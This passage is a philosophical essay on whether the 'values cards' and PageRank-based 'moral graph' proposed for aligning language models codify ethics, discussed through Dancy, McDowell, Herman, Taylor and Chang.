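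On this reading, the second line of "Honest Exchange" means only that details can matter to an honest conversation, and the widow's case doesn't contradict that. A particularist could accept the whole card on the same reading and still hold that what any of its four lines mentions might sometimes count the other way.

However, Dancy writes that there is "no limit to the number of properties which can on occasion be important", and that we can make no sense of the idea of having finished a checklist of them. He is also less friendly to principles than the word "checklist" suggests. He told Kuusela that he does not want to allow for "particularist principles", and in the interview with Marshall he says he has spent much of his time arguing that principles are "at best redundant".

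### Stangl's dilemma

Rebecca Stangl raised a problem for this account in 2006, and Kuusela's paper is a reply to her. She asks which properties get a principle. If every property that can matter gets one, then alongside the principle that bravery is good, Dancy would have to accept that it is good to fold one's hands, one over the other, three times an hour. Folding one's hands this way could be brave if, for example, a prisoner did it as a forbidden signal in front of the guards. The list would be endless, and Stangl thinks anyone who relied on it would be at a disadvantage when making a decision.

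If instead only some of the properties that can matter have a corresponding principle, Dancy has to say which ones. If he says only that a true principle picks out a property that can matter, he is correct, but the claim is trivial because hand-folding can matter too.

Stangl adds that knowing a property can matter gives us very little reason to think it does matter in the case at hand. The claim that a property can matter is also too easy to establish, since one suitable case is enough and no later case could refute it.

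Klingefjord and colleagues explain how to select what goes on a list, which Dancy's 1993 account does not. A line belongs on a card if the card's owner attends to that thing when choosing and considers attending to it part of living well. Hand-folding would fail this test, because the prisoner would say that he folded his hands only to send the signal and that he cared about his comrades. But this test explains why a line is on one person's card by referring to that person's life. Stangl wants to know which properties belong on anyone's list, and their definition of a value does not answer that question.

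### What could earn a place on the list?

Particularists have offered several ways to explain why bravery usually matters morally and hand-folding usually doesn't. Dancy uses the idea of a default reason. In *Ethics without Principles* (2004), he says that some reasons "arrive switched on", although circumstances can switch them off, while others need circumstances to switch them on. Pain is a default reason against an action that causes it, so we need an explanation only when it doesn't count against the action.

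Kirchin (2007), in *Particularism and Default Valency*, defends the idea that some features count as reasons by default. The fact that it is Tuesday can be a reason to give someone a present, but only if something else, such as an anniversary, makes it one. Kindness is a reason without anything else making it one, though other facts can cancel it. In an example of Dancy's, wiping a torturer's brow would be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. Kirchin thinks that particularists don't have to explain why some features have defaults, just as generalists don't have to explain why some features always count the same way.

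McKeever and Ridge argue that the distinction between reasons that count by default and reasons that need an enabler collapses. Suppose that pain counts against an action unless the pain is part of some excellence, such as an athletic achievement, or part of a deserved punishment. These two exceptions are defeaters. But then pain counts against an action only if neither exception applies, so the absence of both is an enabler. Any reason that can be defeated therefore also needs an enabler, and only reasons that nothing can defeat would count by default.

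A defender of default reasons could reply that the absence of an obstacle explains nothing. McKeever and Ridge answer that someone who wrongly assumed a pain was deserved would understand why it counted against the action once they learned that it was not deserved. This seems right, but it makes what needs explaining depend on what people already assume.

McKeever and Ridge accept a version of default reasons based on this thought, in which a consideration is a default reason if the people in a conversation take for granted that it counts a certain way unless someone tells a special story. They adapt an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which rational creatures have such hard shells that they rarely feel pain except during athletic effort. These creatures would probably not find it obvious that pain normally counts against an action.

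This version may be too modest for particularists who want the difference between pain and shoelace colour to hold in every possible world, but it is enough for a values card. Its readers only need to share the expectation that details usually help an honest conversation, and the climber can then treat the widow as an exception and explain why. People who often have to break bad news may not share that expectation, however, so a good list for one group may be a poor one for another.

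Stangl also worries that defaults can't be learned the way Dancy thinks principles can, from single cases, because nobody can see in a single case that a property generally counts a certain way. Stangl considers an alternative from the philosopher Margaret Little, on which experienced people generalise from the many situations they have judged. We rarely come across a stabbing that isn't cruel, so we may presume that the next one will be cruel too. It takes skill to know when such a pattern is robust enough to rely on. But Stangl agrees with Dancy that one case is sometimes enough. Someone who had thought of bullying as harmless and toughening can change their mind after one example, without generalising from many.

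In later work with Mark Lance, Little denies that these generalisations are about what happens most often. They say that fish eggs normally turn into fish, even if the vast majority never do. Lying also normally counts against an action. It doesn't in the board game Diplomacy, but we can understand why only if we know that the players agreed to the game against a background in which lying has its normal force. McKeever and Ridge object that every reason is reliable in some suitably chosen set of circumstances, so Lance and Little still have to say which circumstances are the normal ones. Biology can identify them for fish eggs, but nothing comparable identifies them for details in a conversation.

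Little's proposal, as Stangl describes it, fits the cards better because the interviewer asks people what they attended to in past choices. But an interview may draw on only one remembered occasion, and the finished card does not show how many occasions it is based on.

Kuusela's solution allows people to learn from one case. He argues that Stangl treats two steps as one: putting a principle into words and finding out whether it is true. One case is enough for the first step, because a person can pick out one feature of what happened, for example that it was a lie, and leave out everything specific to that occasion. Whether the resulting principle is true depends on other cases, because a principle is true only if judgements that follow it would generally be correct. "Actions done on a Tuesday are wrong" is a possible principle but a false one, and the principle about hand-folding would be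 false for the same reason.

Kuusela means that we look at different cases to understand what lying does to people, such as misleading them about their options, and therefore why it is usually wrong, not simply to count them. Sometimes one very clear case of bullying is enough for us to understand this about bullying.

This is the best of the answers to Stangl's dilemma, because it keeps the list short and gives a reason for leaving things out. Kuusela admits he is vague about how general a truth has to be, but Stangl also accepts that there is a principle against lying even though it has exceptions.

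Kuusela's test works less well for a list of things to notice. A doctor may ask every patient with a headache whether it came on suddenly. The answer usually makes no difference, but missing the rare case in which it does could be fatal. So an item can belong on a checklist even if it seldom matters. Kuusela mentions that principles can also point to rarer features that are particularly important, but his test depends on what is generally true.

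*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes a view of Ravi Thakral's that may fit such items better. Thakral treats moral principles as generics, which are sentences like "mosquitos have wings". "Mosquitos carry West Nile virus" is also a generic, and we accept it although most mosquitos don't carry the virus. Similarly, a line might belong on a card because what it names is serious when it does matter.

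### A string round the finger

Even a well-chosen reminder may not do everything we use rules for. Millgram compares rules that are only reminders to a string tied round one's finger. The string might remind someone to buy milk, but it cannot be a premise in an argument that they should buy it, and people do use moral rules as premises. A reminder helps by calling to mind the premises that a person will actually use, and after that, he says, it plays no part in the reasoning.

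Millgram prefers a comparison with grammar. People learning a language use its rules to form sentences, defend their own phrasing and criticise other people's. As their ear improves, they find that good style sometimes requires breaking a rule, and that being ungrammatical can be a reason to choose a phrase. So the same consideration can count for or against a phrase, as particularists expect, but the rules are still more than reminders.

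Klingefjord and colleagues want the cards to help justify what a model does. They hope it will give "clear, grounded reasons for its actions" by referring to its alignment target, much as court decisions refer to case law and legal norms. In one demonstration, a member of the team wrote to GPT-4 about a child who did not want to take his prescribed Ritalin. The researchers had instructed the model to retrieve suitable cards, work out which attentional policies applied and base its replies on them.

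Suppose a model in this position tells a parent about the drug's side effects and cites "DETAILS that paint a full picture". The citation helps explain why the model mentioned them, and for that the card only has to work as a reminder. But the parent might ask whether the model was right to mention them. It was, because the parent is deciding whether the child should take the drug, and the side effects bear on that decision. Once the model has given this reason, the card adds nothing to the justification, as Millgram's objection implies.

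Particularists can accept this result. When someone says "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it", Dancy takes them to mean that the action is stealing and is wrong for that reason. He does not think they are inferring the conclusion from a hidden premise about stealing. Kuusela also holds that features of an action justify a judgement about it, and that a principle only shows what the justification depends on.

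Kuusela adds a moral argument against asking principles to do more. If someone gives their grandmother medicine on a doctor's advice and she dies of it, the fault may be the doctor's. But someone who acts on moral advice with disastrous results is still responsible for following it, and Kuusela thinks the same is true of someone who follows a principle. He calls the wish to hand over this responsibility "moral escapism", a term he borrows from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg.

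Still, this falls short of what the comparison with courts suggests. When a judge cites a statute, the statute is part of what makes the decision legally correct, but a reminder cannot be part of what makes a reply correct. A default such as "details usually help" can do more, because it can be a premise in an argument for the reply. But the argument would also need the premise that nothing in this case defeats the default, and that takes judgement about the case. A card could also be a premise in an argument about legitimacy. If many people have endorsed attending to details, that may show that the model was entitled to attend to them, but not that the reply was right.

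### Crutches

In his encyclopedia entry, Dancy calls principles crutches at best and warns that using them "might even lead us into moral error". This is a stricter view than he took when he called them a checklist.

*Moral Reasons* already contains this worry, three pages before the remark about checklists. Dancy blames generalism for many bad decisions in a passage that Smith quotes in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*. He describes a person who refuses to make the decision that the facts obviously call for, because they cannot see how to make it consistent with one they made on a quite different occasion. He calls this "looking away", and thinks generalism encourages people "not to look hard enough at the details" of the case before them.

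Dancy can hold both views. The person he describes insists that a consideration must count now as it did before, but someone can use a reminder without assuming this. The climber can remember that details often matter and still see that they would hurt the widow. Smith agrees that looking away is a mistake, but he does not think telling people to fixate on what is in front of them is the best remedy. If he is right, a list based on other cases may still help someone looking closely at this one.

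Dancy thinks that an experienced judge has something better than a list: knowledge of the range of ways a feature can affect what to do. Competent speakers know the word "and" in much the same way. It often joins two things, but they understand "the smoke rose higher and higher" without comparing it with a standard case. Someone with this kind of knowledge about details would know how they can matter to a coroner, a widow and many other listeners. The card lists details as something to look for, but doesn't describe the different ways they can matter.

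Kuusela defends particularism, but he disagrees that experienced people can simply do without principles. He thinks that the principles a person has internalised direct their attention and form part of their moral outlook, as stories and allegories can too. This is close to a constitutive attentional policy, though Kuusela is not discussing written values for AI models. On his view, a person who writes down what they attend to may be describing part of their moral outlook rather than an aid they should hope to outgrow.

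Other readers of the list may not be as perceptive as the climber. He knew his partner and can see how the news is affecting the widow, so a reminder about details may help him decide what to leave out. A stranger with the same list would probably need the reminder more, but would also be more likely to tell her everything.

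## Is an instruction about where to look already a rule about what to do?

If the stranger does tell the widow everything, a defender of values cards can blame the stranger. "Honest Exchange" lists details among the things to look for, but that line doesn't require anyone to recite them all. On this defence, a card directs people's attention and leaves the decision to them. A list of things to notice would contradict neither McDowell, who denied that anyone could write down what a good person will decide, nor Dancy, who denied that considerations must always count the same way.

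The defence relies on the difference between three kinds of sentence. In each, C is a type of situation, F is something that may be present in it, and A is an action:

- "In C, attend to F."
- "In C, F counts in favour of acting."
- "In C, do A."

Suppose a manager is telling a new colleague what was wrong with his report, and the colleague starts to blush. She can disobey the instruction "When criticising someone's work, attend to signs of embarrassment" only by failing to look. Once she notices the blush, she may soften her words, stop, or carry on because he has finally understood the point. "Embarrassment counts in favour of stopping" is a claim, and it is false if embarrassment is sometimes no reason to stop. Even if it is true, she may continue when the next mistake could lose the company a client. "If he is embarrassed, stop" leaves her nothing to decide once she has seen the blush.

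None of these sentences follows from the one before it. Someone can think that embarrassment always deserves notice without thinking that it always counts the same way. The manager also can't derive an instruction to stop from a claim about how embarrassment counts without knowing whether it outweighs the other considerations.

But an instruction to look can itself be morally right or wrong. Attending is an action, so "attend to F" is strictly a case of "do A". Murdoch would have insisted on this, since M's moral effort consisted entirely of looking again at D. Some instructions to look are wrong whatever happens next. We would object if someone told an interviewer to attend to candidates' accents, even without being told whom to hire, partly because the accents are none of the interviewer's business. So the defence can claim only that a list of things to notice does not settle what its reader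 does after looking.

### Sorting the lines of six cards

Whether the defence works depends on what the cards contain. Six of the cards that Klingefjord and colleagues print have 23 lines in total. They are the three honesty cards, "Religious Adherence", and two parenting cards, "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". Klingefjord and colleagues do not sort the lines by logical form, so the grouping below is an interpretation, and another reader might group a few lines differently.

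A line counted as favouring one side if someone who saw only that line, without the card's title or summary, would know which of two replies it supported. Otherwise, it counted as only directing attention. A third group contains lines that name an occasion or a method for a particular act, such as "OPPORTUNITIES to acknowledge the limits of my own knowledge or perspective".

| Card | Only directs notice | Favours one side | Names an act |
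|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Honest Exchange | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Embodied Authenticity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Religious Adherence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspiring Discipline | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Igniting Curiosity | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 5 |

"SENSATIONS of openness or constriction" is a clear example of a line that only directs attention. The sensations are supposed to show whether the speaker fully endorses what she is saying. If she finds that she doesn't, she may take it back, or finish the sentence anyway because she is a lawyer speaking for a client. "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest" is similar. The boy in the parenting prompt probably lights up at his computer, which is what his parent complains about. Someone following the line could build on that interest or try to limit it.

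Some of the eleven lines that favour one side contain a word of praise, such as "inspire" or "do justice to". Others name a good feeling that comes from acting in a certain way, such as "PURPOSE I feel when I refine my beliefs in light of counter-evidence". Someone who looks out for this feeling has a reason to revise a belief and no matching reason to keep it. A scientist facing a weak objection could give way too soon because being open-minded felt good.

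Of the five lines that name an act, "OPPORTUNITIES to speak from the heart, even when it feels risky or difficult" is the closest to a rule about what to do. It is the only one of the 23 lines that mentions a competing consideration, and it suggests in advance that risk is not enough reason to stay silent. People also rarely call something an opportunity unless they already think it is worth taking, which weakens the defence that an opportunity is just one more thing to notice.

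A few lines are hard to place. "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" is in the first column because consequences can be good or bad, but next to the other lines on its card it reads like a warning. "SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user" is also in the first column, although "genuine" is a word of approval. Moving both would leave only five lines in that column. Only a very generous reading would put most of the 23 lines there.

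The paper also gives four criteria from participants, phrased as questions, in a table that compares values with preferences and rules. One is whether the responder can encourage the woman considering an abortion to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda". Another is whether the responder can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. All four are about whether the responder can do something specific, and a reply that did it would presumably score better. So even as questions, they give more direction than most of the card lines do.

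The table contrasts the question about wiser people with the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader". The question is better advice because it lets the woman choose whom to talk to and doesn't tell her to obey them. But it still recommends an act. The question and the rule differ in how much they leave open and in their purpose, rather than in logical form.

Many of the lines have a direction, as expected, since an attentional policy is by definition a criterion for choosing. The manager, by contrast, can attend to a blush without using it as a criterion for anything. The defence fits the part of the definition about attention but leaves out the part about choosing.

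The defence also requires readers to ignore the summary at the top of each card. The summary of "Inspiring Discipline" is that ChatGPT "should inspire and instill discipline", which plainly has the form "do A". The paper even calls the summary the card's "instructions" in a footnote. But the software leaves the summary out when it searches for cards with similar meanings, so the authors do treat the list as the value itself.

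### Herman's rules of moral salience

Kantian ethics has a precedent for a rule that tells people only what to notice. Kant's test for an action is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same maxim, the principle behind the proposed action. The test applies only to what the person includes in the maxim. Suppose a tenant promises her landlord the rent by Friday, knowing that she will not have it. If she thinks of this as calming him down, her maxim leaves out the lie, so she has to notice that she is lying before the test can help her.

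In 1985, the Kant scholar Barbara Herman proposed that people learn "rules of moral salience", which shape what they perceive as morally significant without stating any duties. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "x is morally salient", where x is a natural feature such as lying, stealing or helping someone. The tenant who has learned that lying is salient will notice the lie and include it in her maxim. She learns whether to go ahead only in the next step, when she asks whether she could will that everyone act this way.

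Herman's rules do not state which way a feature counts. "Lying is morally salient" and "helping others is morally salient" have the same form, although lying usually counts against an action and helping usually counts in its favour. This makes her rules much closer to "attend to F" than to either of the other forms.

A Kantian can accept these rules without treating ethics as a list of duties. According to her publisher, Herman urges readers of *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) to stop seeing Kantian ethics as "a moral system of rules of duty" and finds its central idea in practical rationality. The rules of salience identify the features of a situation that a person then reasons about. According to Tsu, the rules include features based on their relevance to Kant's requirement to always treat humanity as an end. That would answer Stangl's question about which properties belong on anyone's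 list, at least for people who accept Kant's requirement.

Tsu thinks Herman's rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for seeing what matters. In one example, a man promises his girlfriend that he will wear yellow shoelaces on their date. The colour of his laces now matters morally, but no sensible list of rules would mention it. Herman could reply that a rule about promises covers the case. Tsu answers that the man could have this rule and be committed to it, yet still fail to notice the laces. He might be tired and forget about them, then change them at once when his girlfriend reminds him.

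The rules also have exceptions. Causing pain is normally salient, but Tsu doesn't think it is when a nurse draws blood from a willing patient, and lying isn't salient in a game of bluffing. In a passage Tsu quotes, Herman accepts that her rules "cannot be very complex" if they're to guide ordinary people, so they won't list every exception. Tsu concludes that they might sometimes produce "moral hallucination", in which people see moral significance where there is none.

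This objection is much stronger against the claim "pain is morally salient" than against the advice "attend to pain". The blood test may be a counterexample to the claim, but a nurse who follows the advice loses very little. She checks whether the needle hurts, sees that the patient doesn't mind, and carries on. With a frightened child, the same habit would be useful. So Tsu's exceptions show that a list of things to look for cannot define what matters, but they don't show that it is a bad list.

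Tsu uses the shared way of life that McDowell describes to explain how people manage without such rules. Tsu thinks this way of life lets people see what is morally salient even if the salient things have no natural feature in common that could be stated in a rule.

McDowell's use of "salient" creates a deeper difficulty for Herman. In Herman's sense, the tenant's lie, the tenant's poverty and the landlord's worry can all be salient at once. McDowell uses the word only for the one fact to act on. Someone who sees the lie as salient in McDowell's sense already sees what to do and needs no further test, and on McDowell's view no rule could reliably bring a person to see it that way.

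McDowell also denies that we can split this way of seeing into plain awareness of a fact and a separate desire. He finds it highly implausible that someone who does not appreciate how a good person sees situations could understand all of that person's concerns one by one. A newcomer might learn from a list that a friend's trouble matters, and sincerely want to help, but still not see which kind of trouble calls for leaving a party.

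Yet McDowell's account allows a more modest list that would help someone gather the relevant facts without picking out the one to act on. Herman claimed that her rules form the structure of moral sensitivity, but on this view they would only be useful reminders.

Herman's Kantian has a test to apply after noticing the right things. The cards provide no such test, because Klingefjord and colleagues want to approach morality "without relying on some final justification, like a categorical imperative", which is Kant's name for his basic principle. A card that only directed attention would therefore leave the whole decision to its reader's judgement. That may be another reason why most of the lines favour one course of action.

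### Taylor on putting values into words

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's view of values as a language for evaluating options. That view gives little support to the idea that cards only direct attention, because the words of such a language describe an option and judge it at the same time. A person who calls a sacrifice noble has normally already said something in its favour. If values are a language of this kind, we should expect a card to contain such judgements, and a card without them would hardly express a value.

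In his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?*, Taylor also argued that putting a value into words can change our sense of what matters, because that sense is often half-formed. Describing a table as brown, by contrast, does not change the table. Suppose a man has always told himself that he stays in his job out of loyalty. One day he tries the word "fear", and it fits. The new word changes the feeling as well as its name, because he can no longer take the same pride in staying.

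The interviews sometimes seem to have had this kind of effect. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in its first report on the trial that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. That fits Taylor's account, though people might say the same if the chatbot had merely given them a neater way to express what they already thought.

GPT-4 chose much of the wording, and some participants received a card drafted from someone else's interview. Participants could still articulate their values in Taylor's sense, since readers of novels often recognise themselves in sentences a stranger wrote. But someone who accepts ready-made words because they are close enough may never look for better ones.

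A card's wording stays fixed after a participant approves it, but the participant keeps changing. The moral graph partly makes up for this by linking cards to wiser ones. In one story that GPT-4 wrote for the trial, the narrator starts with "Inspiring Discipline", realises that discipline mattered as a way to achievement and personal growth, and moves to "Igniting Curiosity" because curiosity can be "a more powerful driver" of both. Participants judged whether the people in such stories had become wiser.

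Klingefjord and colleagues take the idea behind these stories from Taylor's later books. A person can show that a new outlook improves on an old one by showing what it clarifies, without needing an ultimate principle that justifies both. Taylor calls this an "epistemic gain". The graph can record such a gain, but the person in the story is fictional, and the participants who approve the move need not have made it themselves. Each card therefore fixes one articulation of a value, although people can add later ones to the graph. Fixing the wording doesn't turn the value into a code, just as a diary entry preserves what someone once thought without telling anyone what to do.

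In *A Secular Age* (2007) and the essay "The Perils of Moralism", Taylor criticised the modern tendency to reduce ethics to a code of required and forbidden actions. He argued that no code can foresee every situation, and that a code leaves out the goods that make the required actions worth doing. He was not discussing values cards. The objection about omitted goods applies less to them than to most lists of rules, since a line belongs on a card only if the card's owner cares about what it names. The objection about unforeseen situations would apply to anyone who treated a card as complete.

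### Which lines survive?

The defence holds for seven of the 23 lines as written, because a reader can follow them and still decide either way. But the Meaning Alignment Institute's report describes part of each card as "evaluation criteria", which a person or a model could use to score replies, and this openness makes the seven lines hard to use that way. Suppose one reply encourages the boy's interest in computers and another suggests limiting his time on them. Both could come from someone who noticed his eyes light up, so that line alone gives no reason to score one above the other. The scorer has to find a reason elsewhere, probably in the card's title.

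The makers have also claimed more for the cards than the defence allows. In his talk, Klingefjord said that the list makes it clearer whether someone is following a value. But if a line only directs someone's attention, it may be impossible to tell from their actions whether they are following it. The Institute's page *Our Tech* also says that the format captures how a value "balances concerns and guides attention". Balancing concerns takes more than noticing them, and only the line about speaking from the heart mentions a competing concern.

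The eleven lines that favour one side state or imply which way a consideration counts, so they are more than instructions to notice it. A particularist will therefore expect exceptions, such as the scientist who should have held firm. But the lines don't specify how much the consideration counts, so nobody could apply them to a new case without further moral judgement. They codify roughly what Ross thought general principles could state, and Dancy could accept them as defaults.

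The five lines that name an act are the hardest to defend. With four of them, the reader must still judge when or how to act, and what might be a good reason not to. The line about speaking from the heart leaves less open, because a reader who follows it won't be put off by risk. Yet someone could be right to stay silent because the truth might get a colleague fired.

A defender could rewrite that line as "MOMENTS when I hold something back because saying it feels risky", and "PRECISE PHRASINGS of my message" as "how exact my wording is". Most of the other lines would allow similar changes, and the new versions would leave much more to the reader. But someone who values speaking from the heart thinks it is worth the risk, and might say that the new line leaves out the point.

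## Does tying each card to a context escape the problem?

Someone who values speaking from the heart could keep that line as it is and allow for exceptions by saying when it applies, for example among friends but not in a meeting where the truth might get a colleague fired. Klingefjord and colleagues do something similar for every card. They write that a set of cards alone gives "no way to tell which value to prioritize when", and they designed the moral graph to fill that gap.

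Contexts could help with considerations that favor an act in one situation and count against it in another. "DETAILS that paint a full picture" might guide the climber when he talks to the coroner, while a different card guides him when he visits his partner's widow. In Dancy's terms, the context would be an enabler that someone had written down beforehand. But to settle which card applies, the graph has to rank one set of concerns above another, and almost none of the lines on the cards do that. McDowell's argument bears most directly on this ranking, so the charge of codifying applies more to the links between the cards than to the cards themselves.

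### Scenarios, contexts and links

Besides the participants, a moral graph has four parts:

- Scenarios are situations in which it is unclear how a model should behave. The trial used the three user questions about abortion, homework and the January 6th rioters.
- Moral contexts are short text strings that name a morally relevant aspect of a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress".
- Values are the cards that remain after the researchers merge duplicates.
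- Edges are links between cards. Each link runs from one card to another that participants consider wiser in a particular context.

One scenario can involve several contexts, and the same context can come up in several scenarios. Both the girl considering an abortion and the parent of the boy who won't do his homework might be in distress.

Here, a person considers one value "wiser" than another in a context if, having learned to choose by the first, they "no longer need to choose by" the second. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other one, or balance it with further values. So a parent who moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" thinks that attending to curiosity achieves what discipline was for, and need not think that curiosity outweighs discipline.

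Participants vote on such changes after reading stories that GPT-4 writes. The model first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it then works out what both were "really about", what the second clarified about the first, and how each attentional policy changes, and turns the answers into a first-person story. In the story about discipline and curiosity, whose context is "When motivation is an issue", the narrator is worn out by routines, then chats with a friend about astronomy and ends up happily doing research for hours.

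Each participant judged three of these stories. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that it dropped a link if a substantial minority thought the change went the other way, or if the answers varied too much. Of the 71 possible links with enough votes, it dropped only two for disagreement about the direction.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers wrote their prompts to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. One could easily write a story in which someone drifts from one enthusiasm to the next, finishes nothing, and finally learns discipline. Many readers would probably say that this person had become wiser too. If the same readers approved of both stories, their votes would be better evidence about the stories than about the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how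 far a convincing story can sway people.

### From votes to a ranking

Each link compares only two cards, so Klingefjord and colleagues find a winning card for each context with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A card gets a high score if people consider it wiser than other high-scoring cards.

Suppose that in one context a participant votes that card A is wiser than card B, and another participant votes that card D is wiser than A. Imagine a reader who wanders among the three cards. At each step the reader follows a link to a wiser card with probability 0.85, the usual setting for PageRank, and otherwise jumps to a card at random. No link leads away from D, so from there the reader always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it:

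- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3
- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3)
- D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3)

The 0.05 is the remaining 0.15 probability divided among three cards. Since the scores must add to 1, B gets about 0.18, A about 0.34 and D about 0.47. A and D have one direct vote each, so a simple count would leave them tied. D wins because its vote comes through A, which people already prefer to B.

A card at the end of a long enough chain can outrank a card with more direct votes. If D is at the end of a chain of four cards, it outranks a card with two direct votes from cards that nobody considers wiser than any other card.

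This makes sense only if wisdom carries over from one link to the next, so that D is wiser than A as well as B. For a single person it probably does, because a value that makes A unnecessary should also take care of whatever A took care of. But the votes come from different people. One may think curiosity can replace discipline because both lead to achievement. Another may think some third value can replace curiosity because both bring parent and child closer. It doesn't follow that the third value would get the homework done. Klingefjord and colleagues say they assume some transitivity, which seems to hold for at least one step.

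The trial's 85 values had 100 links between them. A few of the links formed a cycle, leading back to the card they started from, and the researchers ignored these. They also found some evidence that PageRank favours values based on experience. Sixty participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, because nobody had to decide beforehand who counted as an expert, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

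### Is the graph a set of rankings?

McDowell rejects a proposal much like this one when he asks why a good person acts on one concern rather than another. He says uncodifiability rules out even "a set of rankings each relativized to some type of situation", if someone lays them down "in advance of all the predicaments with which life may confront one".

The people behind the cards reject a single ranking for all situations too. Edelman and colleagues criticise standard models of preference for giving each person a "complete, context-independent ordering over all possible outcomes". There is also a statistical reason to keep contexts apart. Suppose people judge whether cards X and Y are wise in two contexts:

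| Context | Approve of X | Approve of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in distress | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Someone has a decision to make | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both together | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

X does better than Y in each context, but Y does far better when we pool the votes. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Accounting for Context* (2026) finds a version of it in a broad class of methods that combine people's moral judgements and ignore context. These methods violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do.

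So a ranking for each context is better than one overall ranking. But the same problem can arise within a context if its cases differ in some important way. Suppose the graph ranks a card about comfort above "Honest Exchange" when someone is in distress. That suits the widow, who doesn't want to hear more about her husband's death. His sister is just as distressed, but she wants to hear everything, because she lies awake imagining something worse. The climber could add a context for distressed people who ask for details. But the sister might then ask while her brother's small children are in the room. McDowell would expect such cases to keep turning up, however many contexts the climber adds.

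The form of the moral graph matches McDowell's description quite closely. Its contexts are types of situation, and PageRank orders the cards within each one. The graph is also meant to do what McDowell thought such rankings could not. Klingefjord and colleagues want anyone to be able to find out why a model acted on one value rather than another, and the answer would be that the chosen value ranked highest in that context.

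One difference is that the links rank values by wisdom rather than weight. When participants say that curiosity is wiser than discipline, they mean that a parent no longer needs to think about discipline. This is a little like McDowell's idea that the salient fact silences other considerations. But McDowell's silencing happens on a particular occasion, for someone who sees that occasion rightly, whereas a link sets a value aside for a whole type of situation, before anyone has seen the particular case.

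### A partial ranking that people can revise

McDowell rules out rankings fixed in advance of all predicaments, and a defender of the graph can point out that nobody has tried to make one. The graph from the trial covers three scenarios, and the Institute planned to keep changing it. When users found a case that a trained model handled badly, they would say which values they wished it had used. The researchers would then update the graph and retrain the model.

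The defender is right about this, but McDowell could accept it and still hold that the outlook is uncodifiable. Like the person who writes down a code in McDowell's example, the climber who corrects his ranking after talking to the sister may only be making it fit what he thought all along. McDowell admits in a note that the line between this and changing one's mind isn't sharp. If every version of the graph needs corrections of this kind, no version captures the outlook behind it. Developers can agree with McDowell and still find the graph useful. But each version works as a fixed ranking until they revise it, and the revision comes too late to help the person whose case exposed the mistake.

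The graph also has gaps. Klingefjord and colleagues think that many conflicts between values are illusory, because one side has only offered a slogan or the two values belong to different contexts. They try to resolve the remaining conflicts by finding a value that both sides consider wiser. This fails about 4% of the time, and they then leave the conflict out of the graph so that the model can use its own discretion.

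McDowell might welcome some discretion, but these gaps occur where voters disagree, not necessarily where a ranking is likely to go wrong. Everyone might agree that comfort comes before detail when someone is in distress, and still think that the sister should hear the details. The unanimous vote would then leave the model no discretion in her case, where it needs some.

By another measure, the graph is much less complete than the 4% suggests. Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 links can connect fewer than 3% of them. Many of the unlinked pairs will seldom compete, as with a card about weapons and one about homework. However, PageRank scores every card it covers, so it can rank two cards that nobody has compared with each other.

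The paper describes one such pair. Participants considered neither "Igniting Curiosity" nor a card about a healthy family environment better than the other, because no obvious balancing value shows when each applies. Suppose we run PageRank on these two cards and "Inspiring Discipline", with one link from discipline to curiosity. Curiosity scores 0.48 and the other two score 0.26 each. Curiosity now ranks above family environment only because people prefer it to discipline. So PageRank can rank one card above another even when participants considered neither better. Developers could avoid this by letting the model choose freely between two cards whenever no chain of links connects them.

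### Values that balance other values

Some links may not rank rival concerns. Klingefjord and colleagues allow for a third value that balances two others, for example by showing when to put honesty before tact. The Institute, which took this idea from Ruth Chang, says it found Republicans and Democrats who had voted for different values but agreed that the same third value was wiser. It says its links are meant to lead to more "comprehensive" values rather than more general ones.

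In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how one option can be better overall when it is better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose a committee has to choose between a very original philosopher and one who knows more about the history of the subject. The members can compare them because originality and historical sensitivity are both parts of philosophical talent. Chang thinks that philosophical talent, as the more comprehensive value, determines how much each part matters, and that most judgements of this kind depend on such a value, even if it has no name. In 1950, for example, two secretaries could have discussed whose boss behaved worse by the standard of what we now call sexual harassment, though they had no word for it.

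Chang argues in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that a more comprehensive value resolves each conflict between morality and self-interest, if anything does, but that different conflicts may need different values. For example, a runner who could either win a marathon or save a drowning stranger has more reason to save the stranger, but the value that explains this may not explain how much of a bonus to give to charity.

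This is closer to McDowell's view than a set of rankings would be. Chang argues that a comprehensive value can't just be a collection of facts about how its parts compare in various circumstances. If it were, two people who agreed that philosophical talent was what mattered could not disagree about how much originality counts, and they obviously can. She compares what unifies the parts to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which explains why the pieces go where they do, but she admits that she cannot say what this unity consists in. Particularists like Dancy treat it as basic that a consideration can matter more in one case than in another. Chang thinks her approach explains this, because a different comprehensive value is at stake in each case.

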